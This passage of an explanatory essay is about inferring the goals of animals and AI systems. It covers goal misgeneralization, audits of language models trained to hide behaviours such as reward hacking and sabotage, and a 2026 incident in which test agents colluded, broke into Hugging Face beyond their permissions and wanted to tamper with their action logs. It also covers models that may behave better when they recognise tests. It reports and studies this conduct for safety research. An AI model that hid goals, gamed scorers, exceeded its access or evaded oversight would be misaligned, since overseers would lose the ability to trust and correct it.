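The researchers assume that the observer knows which features matter to the follower, and that the follower responds to each policy separately. If a poacher avoided the north this month to influence next month's patrols, the method could infer the wrong reward. Even an inferred reward that leads to excellent patrols may not explain why people poach. People who poach to sell ivory and people who poach because they need meat might react to rangers in the same way, but only the second group would stop if given food.

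### Rats whose food loses its value

Psychologists have long tested animals' goals by changing how much the animals value an outcome. In the food world, an experimenter could make the food taste bad. An agent that wants food would then stop eating, but one that wants space might put up with the taste to be alone.

In 1981, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson reported an experiment of this kind, known as *outcome devaluation*. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one type of food pellet, and gave them another type regardless of what they did. They then made each rat dislike one of the two types by following it with an injection of lithium chloride, which causes nausea. In the final test, pressing the lever produced no pellets. Rats that disliked the pellet they had worked for pressed less than rats that disliked the free one.

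Nausea alone cannot explain the difference, because both groups had been ill. The rats also could not have learned during the test that pressing led to something unpleasant. They must have remembered which pellet the lever produced and taken its new value into account, which suggests that they had been pressing to get that pellet.

After long training, rats may keep pressing a lever for food they no longer want. Adams reported in 1982 that devaluing the food reduced pressing in rats that had earned 100 pellets in training, but not in rats that had earned 500. Psychologists call pressing that persists after devaluation a habit. An observer who fitted a reward function to this habitual pressing would infer that the rats wanted a food they would have refused to eat.

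The test can therefore show whether an action depends on the value of its outcome, but not whether that outcome is the animal's terminal goal. For example, a rat that presses a lever for a pellet may want the taste or to stop feeling hungry.

In a 2013 experiment by Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge, a lever appeared shortly before a tube put salt water into a rat's mouth. The water was about 9 per cent salt, roughly two and a half times as salty as the sea, and the rats learned to avoid the lever. Without changing the water, the researchers then used drugs to make the rats short of sodium for the first time in their lives. The next time the lever appeared, the rats jumped on it and gnawed it, although they had not yet tasted the salt water while short of sodium.

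A reward function fitted to the rats' earlier behaviour would have predicted that they would keep avoiding the lever. To predict the change, an observer would have to include the rats' bodily state and its effect on the value of salt. The experiment shows that something the rats had learned to avoid could become attractive without any new experience of the salt. It does not show that they planned to get salt, because in training the salt had come whether or not they touched the lever.

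### Worms in a temperature gradient and mice in a maze

Researchers have also inferred reward functions from animal behaviour. In a 2018 Kyoto University study, Yamaguchi and colleagues let tiny worms move across a surface that was warmer at one end. Some had lived at a constant temperature with food, and others had lived at that temperature without food. The researchers described a worm's state by the temperature and how fast it was changing, then inferred from the worm's movements which states it valued.

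The well-fed worms used both the temperature and its rate of change. They headed for the familiar temperature and also tended to travel along lines of equal temperature. The starved worms moved away from that temperature and seemed to respond only to the temperature itself, not to its rate of change.

We learn more from comparing the two groups of worms than from the fitted reward for either one alone. The comparison suggests that worms treat temperature as a sign of where food is likely to be, so they may value warmth as a means of finding food. But the method would produce much the same result if feeding had changed which temperature the worms liked. To separate these explanations, an experimenter would have to change the link between temperature and food and observe how the worms responded.

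Ashwood and colleagues (2022) analysed Rosenberg and colleagues' recordings of 20 mice that each spent about seven hours in a dark maze. Half the mice were thirsty, and for them one of the maze's 64 dead ends supplied water. Most IRL methods assume that an agent's reward stays the same, but a thirsty mouse drinks and then wants something else. Ashwood and colleagues therefore described the reward as a mixture of a few maps, each assigning a value to every place in the maze, and let the proportions change over time.

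The method produced maps that the researchers could interpret for both groups of mice, but its flexibility makes some explanations harder to test. If a mouse stops visiting the water, the method can reduce the weight on the map that favours that place. The lower weight does not show whether the mouse is no longer thirsty or has become more curious about the rest of the maze. A map can show where and when a mouse wants to go, but explaining why requires other evidence, such as the comparison with mice that were not thirsty.

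### Giving an agent more choices

A helper can avoid inferring another agent's goal by trying to widen that agent's choices instead. Franzmeyer and colleagues had another reason to avoid inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) in their experiments. In the test with the door and the apple, the other agent can show that it wants the apple only if the helper opens the door. IRL requires examples of expert behaviour, but here that behaviour depends on help that the helper has not yet learned to give.

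Counting the states an agent can reach becomes impractical in large environments. The count also treats a state that the agent reaches once in a million attempts the same as one it reaches every day. Franzmeyer and colleagues therefore also used the *entropy* of the agent's future position, a measure of how spread out the possibilities are:

−Σ p(s) log p(s)

where p(s) is the probability that the agent will be in state s after a fixed number of steps. With base-2 logarithms, four equally likely positions score 2 bits. If one position has a probability of 97 per cent and the other three have 1 per cent each, the score is only 0.24 bits. A simpler version measures the entropy of the agent's next action. In a trial on a small grid, all three measures gave the lowest scores in a dead end and generally gave higher scores in open areas.

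Franzmeyer and colleagues report that their helpers did much better than other helpers that had no information about the agent's reward. For theoretical support, they cite Turner and colleagues (2019), who showed that, under certain symmetry conditions, an action that keeps more options open is more likely to be the best one for an agent whose reward function is drawn at random. Giving an agent more options is therefore a good guess when the helper knows nothing else, but a particular agent may not benefit.

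Low entropy can also reflect a strong preference rather than a lack of choice. An animal that receives a reward of 1 for eating eats 73 per cent of the time, so its next action has an entropy of 0.84 bits. If the helper provides food worth twice as much, the animal eats 88 per cent of the time and the entropy falls to 0.53 bits. A helper that maximised this entropy would therefore withhold the better food. The entropy of future positions can have the same fault, because it also depends on where the agent prefers to go.

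Counting reachable states avoids this error, but more options can still make an agent worse off. The dieter with two reward functions takes a doughnut in front of her, although she would rather have had the kale smoothie. A helper that counted her options would leave the doughnut there. It would need some information about what she wants to have a reason to remove it.

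## Finding the goals of trained AI systems

Researchers studying a trained AI system can look up the reward function used in training because engineers wrote it down, whereas nobody has this information about a rat. But knowing the reward function is not enough to determine what goal the system learned, as in the mazes where every door was red.

An engineer who knows the reward used to train an AI system can't identify the system's goal from the reward alone, because many goals would have led to behaviour that earned it. A biologist studying an animal has a similar problem, since many rewards fit the same behaviour.

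### A coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports the first experimental demonstrations of this problem. In one, an agent played the video game CoinRun. The agent starts on the left and avoids enemies and obstacles, and its only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

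*Goal misgeneralisation* means that an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal its designers did not intend. The CoinRun agent scores badly even though its reward function was well written and rewarded only coins. The cleaning robot that tips out its dirt has a different problem, because its badly written reward function gives that behaviour a high score.

An agent that does badly in a new situation may be pursuing the wrong goal, or it may have lost its skills. To distinguish these failures, Langosco and colleagues tested whether an agent's path through a small grid was better explained by a goal of reaching some particular square or by a fixed rule with no goal. For an agent that kept going to the square where the target used to be, the calculated probability that it had a goal was over 99.9 per cent. For an agent that had memorised a single route and got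 stuck after the researchers moved its starting point, the probability was about 7 per cent. The researchers say that this calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

The CoinRun agent's goal might have been to move right or to reach the wall at the end of the level, since either would take it there. The researchers therefore made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and went straight through every time, so its goal was not to reach the wall.

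The permeable wall also revealed a conflict between the two components that the training method uses, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates the value of each state. The critic gave the highest values to states where the agent was touching the wall but had not yet passed through it, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference to its estimates. The agent's behaviour showed that reaching the wall was not its goal, although the critic alone would have suggested that it was. Anyone inspecting an agent to find its goal therefore has to know which component controls its behaviour.

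Two other experiments produced different kinds of mistaken goal. In one, an agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When the researchers then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it went for the gem 89 per cent of the time. In the other, an agent earned a reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, so keys were always scarce. When the researchers reversed the ratio, half of the keys were useless, but the agent had come to treat collecting keys as an end in itself and went out of its way to collect them all before it opened the last chests.

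### Training that separates the goals

According to Langosco and colleagues, goal misgeneralisation can occur only if training is varied enough for the agent to learn robust skills and another goal correlates with the intended one during training but not afterwards. They expect the agent to learn the other goal if it is easier to learn, because it depends on simpler features or provides more frequent feedback. Moving right, for example, seems easier to learn than finding a coin.

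More varied training can help. In CoinRun, the agent did much better when just 2 per cent of the training levels had the coin in a random place. The maze experiments were less encouraging. An agent trained with the cheese always in the top right-hand corner went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. When the researchers trained agents with the cheese at random places within a region around the corner, the agents continued to rely on location until the region was quite large, even though going to the corner no longer guaranteed finding the cheese.

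*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) examines whether a different training objective would help. Agents usually learn to maximise their average reward. Suppose the coin is at the end in 999 levels out of 1,000. An agent that always runs right and misses the coin in the remaining level averages 9.99 out of a possible 10, so training that stops close to the maximum could produce this agent.

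The alternative is to minimise the agent's largest expected regret in any level. The agent that always runs right has a regret of 0 in 999 levels and 10 in the other, so this objective would rule it out. The paper proves that, under its assumptions, approximately maximising average reward can lead to goal misgeneralisation, while approximately minimising the largest regret cannot. In its grid-world experiments, training methods based on regret were more robust than standard training on random levels, although they did not always find the policy that minimises the largest regret. Designers still have to make sure that levels where the goals require different behaviour can occur, because if the coin were at the end of every possible level, an agent that always runs right would have no regret.

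Making an agent more capable does not necessarily correct a wrong goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans by predicting the results of its actions and scoring those results. Better predictions would make it less clumsy in new situations. But if its scores favour the wrong goal, better predictions would also make it better at achieving that goal.

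### Language models with hidden behaviours

A language model's goal is harder to work out than that of an agent in a maze, because its possible goals are not limited to a short list of locations. Researchers have therefore tested their methods on models that they trained to have a known hidden goal. In a 2025 experiment, Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in its reward and to conceal that it was doing so, then asked four teams to investigate it. Three of the teams found the hidden objective.

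A team can take part in such an experiment only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes AI agents that can repeat the same investigation many times, so researchers can measure whether a tool improves the average result.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) extended this approach to 56 models. They chose 14 behaviours, such as flattery, self-promotion, and subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained each behaviour into a model in two ways. One method used 3,000 example conversations that showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other used 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which the model had behaved that way. They then trained each model further, in one of two ways, to stop it from revealing its behaviour, which made 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

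An AI investigator questioned each model, then made ten guesses about the model's hidden behaviour. The investigator succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each model and each set of tools.

| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, and many openings of raw text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, and many prompts for the model to write the user's side | 53.2% |
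| Chat, and many replies whose first words were already written | 51.6% |

In all three of the more successful methods, a second AI system wrote a varied set of prompts. When the investigator had to write its own prompts for these techniques, its success rate was about the same as with ordinary chat. It often did not use the techniques at all, and it never asked the model to continue raw text in two thirds of the runs where it could have. A low success rate can therefore mean that the investigator missed available evidence.

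Having a model write the user's side of the conversation worked especially well on models that gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and behaved normally with everyone else. The investigator rarely discovered this behaviour by chatting with them. But when it asked them to write what a user might say, they wrote messages from users who claimed to work for Anthropic. This suggested what to test next, and the investigator found the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one such model and 14 of 16 on another.

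Sheshadri and colleagues also gave the investigator tools that read or altered the models' internal activity. On models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. They made little difference on models that had learned from conversations and had the same weaker training, and they slightly reduced success on models with the stronger training. One model's hidden behaviour was to cheat on impossible programming tasks by writing in the expected test results. A tool gave the investigator a useful clue by detecting internal features related to the format of programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about coding and failed to find the behaviour.

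The hardest models to investigate had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confession. The average success rate on these models was 22.2 per cent, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. It is unclear which of the 56 models most resembles a system that acquired a hidden goal by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that their models may be easier to investigate than such a system, because the models' training was narrow and may have left clear traces inside them.

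Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) got a better result on an easier problem in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. A person and an AI agent investigated five models together. They identified all three models that had learned to sabotage Anthropic and raised no alarm about the two harmless ones. The problem was easier because the saboteurs had not been trained to conceal themselves. The sample was also small. A method that catches only half of all saboteurs would still catch all three one time in eight.

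### From a behaviour to the reason for it

The success rates in *AuditBench* mostly measure whether an investigator can identify a behaviour, but the behaviour may not reveal the goal behind it. One set of models always flatters the user, and another tries to make the user emotionally attached. Either could compliment the user, just as the food agent and the space agent both eat. An investigator could test situations in which a compliment would make the user less attached, for example by telling the model that the user distrusts people who praise her.

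Some of the 14 behaviours may not serve any goal. For example, one set of models becomes more and more cheerful as a conversation continues, which could be a habit with no purpose, like the blue-shooting robot's response to a colour. The investigator read summaries that described this rising enthusiasm directly, but interpreted it as an attempt to please the user, when a plain description of the behaviour would have been correct.

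### Inferring a reward from a language model

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a more formal way to look for a language model's goals. A language model is a policy in the strict sense, because it assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. Researchers with full access can read these probabilities directly, but they would have to estimate an animal's choice probabilities from many observations. Engineers also often train language models with a reward model learned from people's judgements.

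*Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) describes inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) as a way to interpret reward models, which are hard to understand. It also proposes comparing IRL with cognitive models, which are mathematical accounts of how people infer one another's goals from actions and words. These models could show how much an inferred reward depends on assumptions about how an agent chooses.

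The ambiguity that Cao and colleagues described remains even when a model's exact probabilities are known. Suppose a model gives a kind reply 80 per cent of the time and a blunt one 20 per cent. If the conversation ends there and λ = 1, the reward for the kind reply is higher by log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. If the conversation continues, the 1.39 also includes any difference in the value of what follows each reply, for example if kindness makes the user stay longer.

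Imitation is another possible explanation. Language models first learn to continue text written by people, so a model may produce kind replies because they are common in that text. Suppose it already gave the kind reply 60 per cent of the time before any training with rewards. The difference at that point was log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If the reward training shifted the model from those starting probabilities, it accounts for only the remaining 0.98.

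Researchers can compare an inferred reward with the one used in training, but a match can be misleading. In the original CoinRun levels, a reward for coins fits the agent's behaviour perfectly and is also the training reward, so researchers could wrongly conclude that the agent's goal was to collect coins. A better check is whether the inferred reward predicts what the system does in situations that did not occur in training.

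### What models report about themselves

Language models can also answer questions about their own behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues found that, before they trained their models not to confess, the models often readily admitted their hidden behaviours when asked. They take this as a sign that the models were aware of these behaviours.

The strength of this evidence depends on how the model learned the behaviour. A model that has read thousands of documents about its own flattery could be repeating what it read. A description of the pattern would be stronger evidence if the model had learned only from examples of flattery, because it would have had to recognise what the examples had in common. The models that had learned from documents did confess more readily, at least after the training against confession.

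That training made the models confess much less often, but they all still showed their hidden behaviours more strongly than the original model did. A model's denial is therefore weak evidence if the model could have learned to deny the behaviour.

One of the internal tools altered a model's activity in a direction associated with honest answers. Models altered in this way often confessed to faults they did not have, and the investigator wasted time on false leads. The investigator succeeded 22.3 per cent of the time with this tool, compared with 35.5 per cent with ordinary chat alone.

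Many recent models also write out their reasoning before they act. This reasoning may be more honest than an answer to a question if the model does not expect it to affect how the model is judged. But it could still leave out an influence, as the shoppers' explanations left out the position of the clothes. An experimenter can test a stated reason by changing the circumstance it cites. If a model writes that it is choosing a route because the other is closed, it should reconsider when the experimenter opens the other route.

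### Why agents broke into Hugging Face

In August 2026, an investigation into a break-in by AI agents relied mainly on the agents' written reasoning. The agents, which OpenAI was testing, had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in July. In the test, ExploitGym, each agent had to use a particular weakness in a piece of software to retrieve a "flag", data that would prove it had succeeded. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

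An obvious explanation was that they wanted to steal the answers. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, described the attack that way in July, and Hugging Face's account seemed to fit. As Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, the company said the only customer assets accessed were solutions to ExploitGym and a related test, stored in five datasets.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded instead that the main motive seemed to be finding out how the test was scored. Two METR staff and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI and used AI agents to analyse about 1,300 records of what the attacking agents and others had done and written.

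Within hours of starting to exchange messages, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task, so they did not need to steal the flags. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that the scorer would check how each agent got its flag and fail any agent that had not used the intended weakness. Many were also very confident that their own task was impossible, in which case there was no genuine solution to steal. They still lacked a way to make the scorer accept a flag obtained by other means.

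METR also had an AI system classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for new participants. The system found that 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of other agents' attempts. When it had to pick one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60 and solutions or records for about 30.

The agents were wrong about the scorer. METR believes that OpenAI did not check how the agents got their flags, so they could have passed by just submitting them. An observer who assumed that the agents knew this would struggle to explain why they kept working once they had the flags. Their behaviour makes sense only in light of a false belief, as with the animal that had the rules of the food world backwards.

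An agent's choice of target does not establish its motive, because a record of another agent's attempt might contain both a solution and clues about the scorer, and an agent seeking either would want to read it. METR acknowledges that the two motives were often hard to separate, and that some agents it counted as seeking solutions or records may have wanted them for another reason.

### How firm the finding is

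The evidence about the flags is stronger than the classification. The agents shared their method in messages and confirmed that it worked, so stealing the flags was probably not their motive. They may still have been interested in genuine solutions, which could have helped any agent whose task was possible.

METR did not have time to inspect the classifications in detail. If 15 of the roughly 60 agents in the scorer group belonged in the other group, the two groups would each have about 45. The 100 agents all joined at around the same time, so agents that joined earlier or later may have had different reasons.

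The AI system GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis, and other copies of it made up about 5 per cent of the agents involved. METR found that the system often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and could not rule out that it had been deceptive. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report, though METR states that nothing important to its conclusions was missing except where noted.

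Some evidence suggests that the agents' written reasoning was candid. They wrote openly about cheating, and some acknowledged that the attack went beyond what they had permission to do. Many wanted to tamper with the record of their actions, but they did not seem interested in changing the record of their reasoning. METR suggests this may be because OpenAI tries not to train its models on their written reasoning. If so, the agents had less reason to disguise their motives. But they could have been candid and still wrong about what caused their behaviour.

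Even if METR is right, understanding the scorer was a means to something else. The agents usually wanted to pass, but some risked their own attempts by running experiments to gather information for the others. One agent with plenty of its budget left hesitated to end its attempt early, but other agents persuaded it to go ahead, and it reasoned that its chances were probably close to zero already. Another cancelled an experiment because the risk to its own task seemed greater than the possible benefit.

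A reward for passing their own tests therefore does not explain everything the agents did. They may have valued helping one another or treated messages from other agents as instructions. An OpenAI researcher told METR that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases, which could produce either tendency. METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training.

Researchers could separate some of these explanations by rerunning the test and convincing the agents that the scorer checks only the flag. An agent that only wanted to pass would submit its flag and stop. An agent that wanted to help the others might stay to share the news, and one that was interested in the scorer for its own sake might keep investigating it. METR could not try this on the model that made up about 95 per cent of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident and restricted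 access to it.

### Tests that a model can recognise

When researchers do have access to an AI system, they can run experiments on it that would be impossible with an animal or a person. A rat remembers a fence it has met before, but researchers can start every test with a fresh copy of the same model. They can change one sentence in its instructions and see what difference it makes. They can also examine and alter its internal activity much more precisely than they could a person's brain activity.

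A model may recognise a test and behave differently in it. Suppose one model always behaves well, and another behaves well only when it thinks someone is testing it. The two will act the same in every test the second model recognises, so repeating those tests would not distinguish them. The coin at the end of the level posed the same problem, because the agent could have been seeking either the coin or the wall beside it.

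Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, measured how easy it is to tell tests from real use. They used Petri, a tool in which one AI system stages scenarios to test another, to look for models that cheat on coding tasks. Their measure, the realism win rate, is higher when the staged conversations are harder to tell from real ones. It rose from 4.6 to 32.8 per cent when they gave Petri instructions, tools and code from real use.

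The models cheated about as often in the more realistic tests as in the less realistic ones. They may not have been adjusting their behaviour to the test, in which case the earlier results were a fair guide to how they would behave in real use. But they may still have recognised the more realistic tests as tests, and behaved better in both kinds than they would in real use. Comparing the same model's behaviour on similar tasks in tests and in real use would help to separate these explanations, provided that someone could detect the cheating in both.
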